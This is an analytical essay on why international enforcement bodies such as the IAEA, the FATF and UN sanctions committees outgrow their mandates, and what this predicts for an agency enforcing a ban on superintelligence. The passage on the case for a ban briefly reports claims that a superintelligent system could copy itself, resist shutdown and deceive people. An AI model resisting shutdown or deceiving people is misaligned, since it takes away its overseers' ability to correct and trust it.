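# Mandate Expansion in International Enforcement Bodies and What It Predicts for an Agency Banning Advanced AI

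## The argument, and what counts as mandate expansion

States sometimes create an international body to enforce a prohibition, such as a ban on using nuclear material for bombs, laundering drug money, or trading with a particular regime. Several of these bodies now do much more than their founders asked. They have taken on new aims, begun policing more countries and people, gained stronger powers, or outlasted the emergency that led to their creation. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states have formally given an international organization. Mandate expansion is any growth in the organization's purposes, targets, powers or lifetime beyond its original mandate, whether or not states approved.

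Mandate expansion has become a practical concern because a growing number of politicians and scientists want governments to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. A worldwide ban would need a body, here called an AI-ban agency, to check that countries and companies comply. The agency would start with considerable powers, and it is reasonable to ask what powers it would have after thirty years.

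Much of the evidence comes from three existing bodies. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to keep its help out of weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added the job of checking that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The agency's inspectors do the checking but cannot punish anyone. Its board of 35 governments can report a violator to the UN Security Council.

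The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a looser organization. The Group of Seven, made up of large, rich democracies, set it up in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has no founding treaty and only a small secretariat in Paris. Its members write standards, review one another's laws and publish lists of countries that fall short, while national governments and banks put the standards into practice.

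All fifteen members of the Security Council sit on each of its sanctions committees. The Council usually creates a committee when it imposes sanctions on a country or an armed movement, and in many cases the committee decides which people and firms go on the sanctions list. UN member states then have to freeze the assets of those listed and refuse entry to the listed people.

In all three cases, others do most of the enforcing. Such a body can gain a much larger formal mandate while governments ignore it, and it can also become very powerful with a few dozen staff.

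### The argument in four steps

The worry about an AI-ban agency runs like this:

1. International bodies that enforce a prohibition tend to expand.
2. An AI-ban agency would be a body of that kind.
3. So an AI-ban agency would probably expand.
4. Expansion could end in control over far more than AI.

Each step of the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. The first relies on well-known cases, and bodies become well known partly by growing. Few people write histories of committees that did their job and closed. The three examples of growth might therefore be exceptions among bodies that mostly didn't grow, and only a count across many organizations can show whether they are.

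The second step claims that an agency banning advanced AI would resemble existing enforcement bodies, and supporters of a ban have partly conceded this. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, compares making advanced AI to the "largely traceable" process of making nuclear weapons, and treats non-proliferation as a sign that a treaty could work. If the nuclear precedent is evidence that a treaty is feasible, the growth of nuclear inspections must also count as evidence of how the agency might develop. The comparison is imperfect, because nearly everyone needs computers at work and hardly anyone needs enriched uranium. An AI-ban agency would therefore have more to expand into, but it would also inconvenience far more people and so face more opposition than the IAEA ever has.

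The third step infers that the new agency will behave as enforcement bodies in general do. The inference fails if the founders design the agency not to grow, for example with a sunset clause (a rule that a power lapses on a set date unless states renew it), or if a great power refuses every extension. It is stronger if the founders write the expansion into the treaty.

The fourth step is the weakest as it stands, because it establishes only a possibility. An agency might expand for decades without leaving the subject of AI, by inspecting smaller data centres, with better instruments, for longer than anyone planned. The step needs a route out of AI and some idea of how likely that route is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of expansion is 80% and the chance that an expanding agency comes to control much beyond AI is 5%. The chance of the bad outcome is then 4%, and making expansion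 certain raises it only to 5%. So evidence about how often such bodies grow, which is most of the historical evidence, can hardly change the answer. The answer depends far more on how likely an expanding agency is to move beyond AI. Four percent may still be too much if the outcome is bad enough, but it has to be weighed against the danger that the ban is supposed to reduce.

### Four kinds of expansion

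The word "expansion" covers changes of very different weight, and it helps to sort them by what grows.

| Kind | What happens | A past example | A possible case in an AI-ban agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The organization takes on a new aim | In 2001 the FATF added terrorist financing to money laundering | An agency against superintelligence starts to police AI-written propaganda |
| Reach | The same rules apply to more countries, firms or persons | UN sanctions on the Taliban came to cover al-Qaida members anywhere in the world | Limits on a few giant data centres extend to university computers |
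| Means | The organization gets more intrusive powers for the same aim | A 1997 protocol lets IAEA inspectors visit places with no declared nuclear material, in countries that accept it | Inspectors who used to count chips may now read source code |
| Life | A temporary body or measure continues or becomes permanent | The FATF worked under fixed terms until 2019, when its mandate became open-ended | A pause "until rules are ready" lasts for decades |

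A bigger budget or staff does not count as mandate expansion, though the two often occur together. A mandate that was broad from the start does not count either. The rows also differ in their importance to the four-step argument. Expansion of purpose is the most direct way for the agency to move beyond AI. Expansion of reach has that effect only if it goes very far, since a rule that covers every computer is in effect a rule about computing. More intrusive means and a longer life do not by themselves take the agency beyond AI, but they make such a move more consequential when it comes.

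The term "mission creep" is narrower than "mandate expansion". It means growth in small steps that the founders did not intend, and people use it as a criticism. The FATF took on terrorist financing in a single open decision in the weeks after the attacks of September 2001, so that expansion was not mission creep, even if one thinks it was unwise.

In all of the table's past examples, governments made the formal decision to expand the mandate. Expansion can also come from the staff, who may read an old power broadly or present governments with a plan that only the staff understand well enough to question. Principal-agent theory, which treats states as employers and the secretariat as their employee, uses the term "agency slack" for staff action that the states did not want. The choice of remedy depends on whether governments wanted the expansion, because strict supervision of the secretariat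 does nothing about growth that the supervising governments want.

State approval of an expansion is weaker reassurance than it sounds, though, because everyone who voted may have consented while most of those affected did not. The fifteen governments on the Security Council can bind all 193 members of the UN. The FATF has about 40 members, while some 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards.

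Expansion also differs from abuse, which is the use of a power for ends that the mandate rules out. An inspector who passes a company's trade secrets to his own government abuses a power the agency has had since its founding, without any expansion. The wider access that IAEA inspectors gained in 1997 was an expansion but not in itself an abuse. More power creates more opportunities for abuse, but evidence that an agency's powers grew doesn't show that it abused them. Much of the persuasiveness of the argument's fourth step comes from treating expansion and abuse as the same thing.

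### What a ban would cover, and what an agency would do

Superintelligence has no settled definition, so the wording of a ban would determine how much the agency has to police. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have sponsored a bill to ban it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the time they introduced the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first test was whether a system beats human performance in most domains. A ban that starts at parity with humans catches systems earlier, and probably catches more of them, than one that starts above parity. The test in a British bill is whether a system could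 seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing the human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. An enforcement body could interpret either kind of test more broadly over time without any change to the law's text.

The case for a ban starts with the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, and that no technical means of controlling one is in sight. Miotti adds that even if one brilliant scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. If that is right, safety research alone is not enough, and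 some authority has to hold everyone back.

Opponents mostly argue on other grounds. President Donald Trump treats AI as a race with China and told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Others accept the danger but doubt that a ban is the right response. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

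The agency's daily work would follow from how companies build advanced AI, which takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. Miotti points out that few firms are involved in producing them: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the necessary lithography machines, and NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. An agency could therefore track chips, monitor large data centres and inspect what runs in them. In Miotti's proposal, states would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The three older bodies divide the work in the same way, with an international body checking compliance and states enforcing it.

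Miotti also concedes that, as algorithms improve and chips get more efficient, the resources needed for superintelligence may shrink within a few years until monitoring becomes impossible. Miotti offers this as a reason to hurry. It is equally a reason to expect that an agency with a fixed list of large sites would soon ask for a longer one, because it would have to monitor more sites to enforce the same ban.

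### The state of ban proposals in December 2026

The present debate dates from October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public consents. Browne, who signed, counts more than 800 prominent signatories. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, who come from opposite ends of American politics. The signatories did not specify who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

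Legislators followed in September 2026. The British bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, would require the government to seek a global ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and the government declined to back this one while it explored narrower measures (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, a threshold the largest models had already passed in 2023. Stan reports that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had clear rules, after which every company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from it. Roll Call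 reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions.

This would be a national department, though the bill would have it work with the State Department towards international agreements. It would license an industry from the start as well as enforce one prohibition, so much of what critics might later call expansion would already be in the founding text. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

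At the UN in the same week, governments asked for less. Leaders from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission were the first to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The text contains no ban or penalties, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day after that, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

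China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, have since taken small steps toward cooperation on AI. During President Xi Jinping's state visit of 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). By 11 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In between, the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

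Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, notes that the accord does not legally require the companies to act, and is sceptical about a treaty between the two powers. Past agreements on strategic arms came either between rough equals or after one side decided that it could not win, and some in Washington want to extend the American lead to two years before negotiating. This is a reason to doubt that an AI-ban agency will be created soon. It also suggests that, if the agency is created, one government may have much more say than the others in what it becomes.

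The latest calls came at the start of December. OpenAI asked for limits on how powerful superintelligence may become, and Anthropic asked for a pace of development that safety measures can match (*OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI*, Euronews, 2026). Neither request amounts to a ban, but Sanders again asked Congress for one in a Senate speech (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella, 2026). Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. So far, an international agency to enforce a ban exists only in draft treaties by researchers and campaigners.

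## Why international organizations outgrow their mandates

No AI-ban agency exists yet, so a forecast about one has to rest on an explanation of why older organizations grew. To explain that growth, political scientists who borrow from economics look at how well governments supervise the people they employ. Others, who borrow from sociology, look at what those employees come to believe about their job, and lawyers look at how judges and diplomats read founding treaties. Which explanation is right matters because a remedy for one cause can do nothing about another. For instance, precise treaty wording won't help much if practice can override it.

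### Governments as employers

Principal-agent theory began with relationships like the one between a client and a lawyer. The lawyer knows more about the work than the client, who can't watch all of it. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies this theory to international organizations, with member states as the principals and the organization as their agent. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can take back.

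States delegate to an agency when they expect the benefits to outweigh the work of supervising it and the harm from its mistakes. Inspection is an easy case because rival governments rarely want each other's inspectors on their soil but may admit a neutral team, and one trained staff is cheaper than dozens. Hawkins and colleagues expect less delegation where states want very different things, or where the voting rules don't match the real distribution of power. States therefore tend to found agencies at moments of unusual agreement, and the agencies remain after the agreement fades.

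The theory is mainly concerned with agency slack, which can be either shirking, where an agent makes too little effort, or slippage, where it moves policy towards its own preferences. Only slippage can expand a mandate, but shirking is also a failure of supervision. An inspectorate that quietly inspects less than it should is as poorly supervised as one that inspects too much.

Hawkins and colleagues also separate discretion from autonomy. Governments grant discretion on purpose when they set a goal and let the agent choose the method. Autonomy is the freedom the agent still has once all the controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. A loosely worded mandate is therefore poor evidence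 that an agency is out of control.

Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* takes a list of controls that principals can use over their agents from the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins. Principals can write a tight contract, screen the people they appoint, demand reports, and give several agents opposing interests so that they check each other. In an international body, the principals are governments, which usually choose the head, approve the budget, read the reports and keep a veto over new measures.

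Major donors can limit an organization's growth even when they are outvoted. In the World Health Organization (WHO) each state has one vote, and after 1960 developing countries, the main recipients of its technical help, held a two-thirds majority. The budget rose steeply on the director-general's recommendation, despite protests from the major donors. But in 1967 the director-general agreed with key states to cap the budget's annual growth, because the donors might otherwise have withdrawn their support. The United States could not have stopped the increases with its single vote, but it could have done so by withholding its money, since it alone paid about a quarter of the budget.

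According to Cortell and Peterson, whether controls fail depends on whether an organization's rules let staff act without permission and how many states must agree to reverse what the staff did. If staff need no permission and reversal requires near-consensus, staff can change the rules by themselves and the change is likely to last. Their example is the World Trade Organization, which then had 146 members and worked by consensus. Its judges gave non-state groups a new standing in trade disputes.

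If staff need prior permission from a large and divided membership, the mandate hardly changes. If a few states hold control, staff can do little on their own, but they have few governments to persuade. An agency that answered mainly to the United States and China would be in that position. Its staff could expand the mandate only by convincing both governments, which is harder than acting alone but much easier than convincing 190.

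The main criticism of the theory comes from Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). A lawyer has his own interests before he meets a client, but states create an international organization and write its mission, so the theory has to explain why its aims would differ from theirs. The standard explanation, which William Niskanen developed for American government agencies, is that officials want bigger budgets and more turf. But many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations in the 1990s.

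Hawkins and colleagues reply that the framework makes no fixed assumption about what anyone wants. The researcher fills in the preferences, and the agents could be altruists with limited information as easily as empire-builders. That answers the objection. But because the theory fits both kinds of agent, we can use it to work out how far staff can go, but not which direction they will take.

### Staff who define the problem

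Barnett and Finnemore look for the missing direction in the work of Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy. On this view, officials have authority that is largely independent of the governments above them, because people accept decisions based on general rules, which seem impersonal, and defer to those who know more than they do. Both effects are strongest when officials don't appear to be exercising power. The World Bank's experts long had far more influence over development policy than the bank's share of aid money would suggest. UN peacekeepers gain influence by claiming that they only carry out the Security Council's resolutions.

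Staff with this kind of authority can define the problem their organization addresses, a power that budget controls barely limit. The UN refugee agency's working definition of "refugee", for example, strongly affects who receives protection. After the Cold War, officials in several organizations argued that security concerned individuals as well as states, and that poverty or environmental damage could threaten it. Once governments accept this broader meaning, a body with a security mandate has grounds to work on elections and human rights, even though the text of its mandate has not changed.

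An agency banning advanced AI would have many opportunities to redefine its terms, since somebody has to decide which abilities count as dangerous. But governments, rather than staff, may do the redefining, as one of Barnett and Finnemore's own examples suggests. During the struggle against apartheid, the Security Council classed South Africa's human rights abuses as a threat to security, which gave the UN grounds to get involved. UN staff may have helped prepare that decision, but the governments on the Council made it.

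Barnett and Finnemore's later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), starts from the observation that international organizations are bureaucracies with authority to make rules, and that making rules is a way of exercising power. Officials may extend a programme in good faith, because they think the job can't be done properly without the extension, and their sincerity probably makes them more persuasive.

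The WHO's history shows fairly precisely what such staff want. Cortell and Peterson describe medical staff who pushed the organization into new fields against the wishes of powerful members. They issued quality guidelines for drug manufacturing in 1970 despite American opposition, helped produce a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes in 1981, and worked from 1998 on a tobacco treaty, which states completed in 2003. WHO leaders resisted other kinds of growth. In 1983 the director-general, Halfdan Mahler, warned developing countries against luring the WHO into fields beyond its constitution. In 1989 his successor, Hiroshi Nakajima, brokered a compromise over the Palestine Liberation Organization's application for membership after the United States threatened to withhold its contribution if the application succeeded.

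So the doctors expanded their work where the subject looked like medicine and held back where it looked like diplomacy. If this generalizes, the professional background of an agency's staff suggests where it is likely to expand. Computer scientists working as inspectors would probably press for better measurements and access to more data centres. They would have less professional interest in policing propaganda, though a government might well want them to do it.

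The sociological approach does not explain when staff succeed. This is Cortell and Peterson's main criticism, and their evidence supports it. In all three disputes, over drugs, breast-milk substitutes and tobacco, the staff got their way only by allying with a two-thirds majority of states. Barnett and Finnemore acknowledge that their approach yields no laws of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow". They argue that anyone who understands what a bureaucracy is can explain why certain behaviour is possible, or even probable. That is a fair defence of a historical method, but such explanations are of little use for forecasting.

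Cortell and Peterson use professional culture to explain the direction in which an organization's mandate expands, and voting rules to explain the limits of that expansion. This approach is sensible, but the two organizations they studied can only illustrate it, as they concede, because the cases don't separate the effect of one rule from that of another.

### How law widens powers without an amendment

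Changing an organization's founding treaty is slow, and states seldom do it. They have amended the UN Charter only a few times, mostly to enlarge its councils. Yet the UN does many things the Charter does not mention, and judges have generally allowed this.

The doctrine that permits this took shape after a series of attacks on people working for the UN. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state it held responsible, for the victims as well as for itself. The Charter does not expressly give the UN power to claim for victims, but in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the majority held that the UN had this power. They reasoned that the Charter also confers powers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

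The judges reasoned that the UN has to send people into dangerous places, and that these people can't do their work without protection. If they had to rely on their own governments for it, they would lose their independence from those governments, so the UN itself must be able to bring claims on their behalf. Lawyers call this an implied power. The judges added that an organization's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions, which its founding documents define only in part and which also develop through practice. An organization's regular practice therefore becomes evidence of its powers.

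Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, saw no implied power to draw on. He argued that an implied power must serve a power the treaty expressly grants, not just help with the organization's work in general. The disagreement matters a great deal because few useful activities would fail a test that required only a connection to a purpose as wide as peace.

The International Court of Justice went further thirteen years later, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). The UN had sent troops to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and the General Assembly asked the court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which all members have to share. Some argued that they were not, because peace and security belonged to the Security Council and the Assembly could only make recommendations. The judges decided by nine votes to five that members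 had to pay, reasoning that the Security Council's responsibility for peace was primary but not exclusive.

Three pieces of their reasoning make it easier for any organization to grow:

- If the UN can plausibly present an action as appropriate to one of its stated purposes, judges presume that the action is within its powers.
- No one has the final word on the Charter. Governments rejected proposals in 1945 to give that role to the court, so each UN organ "must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".
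- Settled practice counts. Every year since 1947 the Assembly had voted money for unforeseen costs of keeping the peace, usually without a single vote against.

A state that objects to a new activity has to overcome a presumption that the activity is within the organization's powers. The organization itself judges what those powers are, and each year the activity continues adds to the precedent for it.

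Sinclair (2017), in *To Reform the World*, traces mandate expansion in three organizations. The International Labour Organization began by setting labour standards and moved into technical assistance. The UN turned from collective security to peacekeeping, and the World Bank from reconstruction to development and then to governance. In an interview for Victoria University of Wellington's *Nation building and the making of modern states* (2017), Sinclair says of armed peacekeeping that "there's nothing in the charter about that". He argues that officials and lawyers were motivated by a shared idea of progress and used law to justify each extension as necessary for making modern states on a broadly Western model. However, all three bodies had very broad purposes from the start, and an inspectorate with one prohibition to enforce has fewer grounds for justifying expansion.

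The court has stopped a specialized body from going beyond its mandate. In the 1990s the WHO's assembly asked it whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The assembly reasoned that prevention was the only adequate response to the health effects of nuclear war, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to answer because the question fell outside the WHO's powers. The WHO could study the medical effects and prepare for them, but those effects would be the same whether or not the weapons' use was legal. The judges explained that international organizations, unlike states, have no general competence, only powers tied to the purposes their members gave them. They called this the "principle of speciality".

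This ruling may be more instructive for an enforcement body than the two earlier opinions, because prevention is the obvious argument for widening a narrow mandate. An agency charged with preventing superintelligence could claim an interest in chip research, university courses, and almost anything else that might contribute to it. The ruling gives opponents a good argument against such claims but no easy way to use it. The judges could rule in 1996 because the WHO itself had asked for their opinion, and a state that objects to an organization's conduct usually cannot take the organization to that court.

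The democratic objection is that if practice can widen a treaty, a majority of member states can bind the minority to something their parliaments never ratified. Defenders of implied powers answer that no treaty can foresee every need, and that states accept this risk when they sign up to vague purposes and decline to appoint anyone to rule on what those purposes mean. That answer is stronger for the UN than for a body whose members thought they had agreed to something specific.

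The legal account has a different weakness, since legal permission to grow doesn't cause an organization to grow. The Congo operation led to a crisis over the UN's finances and constitution. Although the court had upheld UN peacekeeping, it stayed modest for about two decades afterwards because governments no longer wanted to use that legal power.

### A model of shocks, vetoes and sunset clauses

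A simple example shows how an expansion can remain in place after support for it fades. Suppose an agency has two member states, and both must agree to any change in its rules. The rules are scored by strictness, with higher numbers for stricter rules. Each state has an ideal score and prefers rules closer to it. The lenient state's ideal is 2, the strict state's is 8, and the current rules score 4.

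The rules cannot change, because the member who prefers 2 would refuse any increase and the member who prefers 8 would refuse any decrease.

Suppose a disaster then frightens both governments, and the lenient member's ideal moves to 7 and the strict member's to 9. The current rules, at 4, are three steps from the lenient member's ideal, so it will accept stricter rules anywhere below 10. The strict member is five steps from its ideal, so it will accept anything up to 14. If the agency's staff write the proposal and want 12, they can get almost 10. Without the staff, the two members would have settled between 7 and 9.

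Then the alarm passes and the ideals return to 2 and 8. The lenient member would welcome any reduction. The strict member is two steps from its ideal, so it will reject anything below 6. Both prefer 8 to anything higher, so they settle between 6 and 8, and the rules do not go back to 4. If the staff control which proposals come to a vote, they can propose nothing, and strictness stays near 10.

| Stage | Ideals | Rules at the start | Changes that both accept | Result |
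|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 2 and 8 | 4 | None | 4 |
| Shock, staff write the proposal | 7 and 9 | 4 | Between 4 and 10 | Almost 10 |
| Calm, members bargain freely | 2 and 8 | Almost 10 | Between about 6 and 10 | Between 6 and 8 |
| Calm, staff control proposals | 2 and 8 | Almost 10 | Between about 6 and 10 | Almost 10 |
| Calm, after a sunset clause takes effect | 2 and 8 | 4 | None | 4 |

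The last row shows the effect of a sunset clause that restores the old rules once the shock is over. With the rules back at 4 and the ideals at 2 and 8, the strict member can't renew the expansion alone because the other member can veto it. Without the clause, the strict member could use its own veto to keep the expansion in place. If the clause runs out while both governments are still frightened, they will renew the expansion.

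The ratchet comes from the veto and doesn't require ambitious staff. If the members bargain by themselves throughout, they settle between 7 and 9 during the shock, and the rules end up between 7 and 8 afterwards. That may be even worse for the lenient member than the outcome when staff overreach, because rules near 10 bother the strict member enough that it makes concessions. Cortell and Peterson make the same point without numbers, arguing that changes staff have made on their own tend to last where a new bargain needs unanimity.

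The ratchet can also turn the other way. Suppose a wave of distrust moves the ideals to 1 and 3. The members then cut the rules to between 2 and 3, and the cut sticks when the ideals return to 2 and 8, because a veto preserves whatever is in place. To explain a tendency to grow, one must also assume that frights are more common than waves of distrust, or easier for staff to exploit. That may be true of enforcement bodies, which deal with danger, but it needs its own evidence. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, a political scientist who has compared emergency powers in several organizations, finds that some lasted and some did not.

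The model also assumes that governments are short-sighted. A lenient member that knew the alarm would pass, and expected the staff to block any later reduction, would bargain harder. Suppose the shock and the calm last equally long. If the rules stay at 4 throughout, the lenient member is three steps from its ideal in the shock and two in the calm, for a total of five. A permanent move to 7 would put it zero steps away and then five, which is also a total of five. A permanent move to 8 would put it one step away and then six, for a total of seven, so it rejects anything above 7. With a sunset clause, the same government needs to consider only the shock, so it will again accept almost 10. Sunset clauses may thus make emergency powers stronger while they last, because governments risk less by granting them.

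Other omissions matter more for the cases. The model's single line can represent stronger means or wider reach, but a new purpose is more like a second line at an angle to it. Real members differ in power, and they can cheat, stop paying or leave. Staff can also reinterpret a rule without proposing a change. Finally, members' ideals in the model move for outside reasons, whereas Barnett and Finnemore would expect a long-lived agency to influence what its members want. If it does, the lenient member's ideal may never return to 2, and when the rules came up for renewal under a sunset clause, both governments would have come to favor them.

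### Predictions that the cases can test

The theories agree that organizations can outgrow their mandates but differ on how it happens. The historical record can help settle those differences.

| Explanation | Who starts an expansion | When | Does it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent theory | Governments whose aims have changed, or staff whom governments can't easily overrule | After a shock that brings governments together, or, for staff acting alone, while governments are divided | Seldom if reversal needs consensus; more easily if powers lapse or a big payer objects |
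| Bureaucratic authority | Staff, in fields that their profession regards as its own | Gradually, with or without a crisis | Seldom, because governments come to share the new definition of the problem |
| Implied powers and practice | Whichever organ acts first | When the action fits a stated purpose and few members resist | The activity may shrink, but the precedent remains |

The timing column helps show who drove an expansion, because governments can grant new powers more easily when they agree, and staff can take them more easily when governments disagree. An expansion by formal vote a few weeks after a disaster therefore suggests that governments drove it. If the expansion instead appears in a secretariat's guidelines in a quiet year, while the members are quarrelling, staff are the more likely source.

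A vote for a change doesn't prove that governments drove it, because staff may have written the proposal and persuaded them. It helps to know who wrote the first draft and whether any government had asked for it. Principal-agent theory would be hard to defend if staff regularly gained powers that member governments opposed and could easily have blocked. The case for bureaucratic authority would look weak if the ideas nearly always came from governments. Implied powers would explain little of the growth if organizations expanded mostly through new treaties and protocols that each state was free to refuse.

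Whether a power was reversed is probably a cleaner test than who first thought of it. Archives are a poor guide to where an idea came from, and officials and ministers both have reasons to claim credit for it or disown it. The public record usually shows whether a power lapsed and who voted to renew it.

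## The IAEA: wider inspections under an existing treaty

The IAEA's inspections are a good first test of these explanations. In the 1990s the agency's staff had to divide the powers they wanted into those they thought they already had and those they would have to request. The states under inspection could refuse, and several did. Most of this happened under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which states have never amended.

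### From single reactors to everything a country holds

The IAEA's statute let it inspect material and equipment that it had supplied or arranged, and other items if the states concerned asked it to. Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, explains that states usually made such requests because the supplier country had made inspection a condition of the sale. Each inspection agreement covered only the items it listed, so a government could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and build another that they had no right to see.

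The rules soon covered more kinds of plant. The agency's board approved procedures for small reactors in 1961 and extended them to large ones in 1964. By 1968 a redesigned set also covered plants that make nuclear fuel and plants that reprocess used fuel to separate out the plutonium.

The largest expansion of the IAEA's reach came from outside the agency, and governments made it openly, by treaty. The NPT, in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, inspection and analysis) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The resulting comprehensive safeguards agreements still use a model text from 1972, INFCIRC/153. The five states recognized as nuclear powers under the NPT are exempt, which has made many later arguments about fairness more bitter.

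Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors work much like auditors. The operator divides a plant into areas and keeps accounts for each one. At intervals the operator measures what is there, the inspectors check the measurements, and both look at one sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the measured stock is 109.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error or residue in the pipes. The agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make a bomb: 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium.

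According to Bytchkov and Carlson in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, the inspectors' working goal was to detect the loss of one such quantity from a plant in good time. They followed a standard approach for each type of plant and drew a conclusion for each accounting area. Reactors of the same type got much the same treatment wherever they were, so it was hard to accuse the inspectors of bias.

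But the sum can only reveal the loss of material that a state has declared, so a country that processes undeclared uranium in a secret plant can have perfect accounts. For 1976 the agency reported no diversion of a significant quantity in any of the 40 states it had inspected. It published much the same finding every year until 1991.

### Iraq, North Korea and incomplete declarations

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and regular inspections. In its report for 1990, the IAEA concluded that the nuclear material under its safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. Then Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council sent in inspectors with far greater powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had worked on enriching uranium with electromagnets, centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods, and had separated small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory.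 Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by autumn 1993. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they had no routine reason to enter.

The inspectors had checked what Iraq declared to them. In its next annual report, the agency admitted that a state could break its agreement undetected, "particularly at non-declared facilities".

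North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single round. Part of any batch of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio between the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds. American satellite images also suggested a hidden waste store.

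Until then inspectors had mainly checked whether a declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was present in the stated amounts. They now also had to check whether it was complete, meaning that the state had listed everything it should. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors can report that they found no sign of a secret plant but cannot prove that none exists, however many visits they make.

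Governments took the formal steps. In 1991 the General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit, asked the director general to verify that South Africa's nuclear inventory was complete. In February 1992 the IAEA's board affirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements cover undeclared as well as declared nuclear material.

Whether this gave the agency a new power is still disputed. Mayhew holds that the power had always existed, because the agreements cover "all" nuclear material, and that only habit had kept inspectors at declared sites. Bytchkov, whom Mayhew interviewed, accepts that the general right existed but points out that the detailed procedures in the same agreements deal with declared plants. The procedure best suited to inspecting undeclared sites was the "special inspection", which the agency had formally invoked three times before 1992, always at declared sites.

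In the cases about the UN's powers, settled practice helped an organization to grow. At the IAEA, twenty years of practice favoured a narrow reading, and the board had to override it by going back to the text. Lawyers can call the result an old power, but for a state under inspection it was an expansion of means, because inspectors began asking for things they had not requested before.

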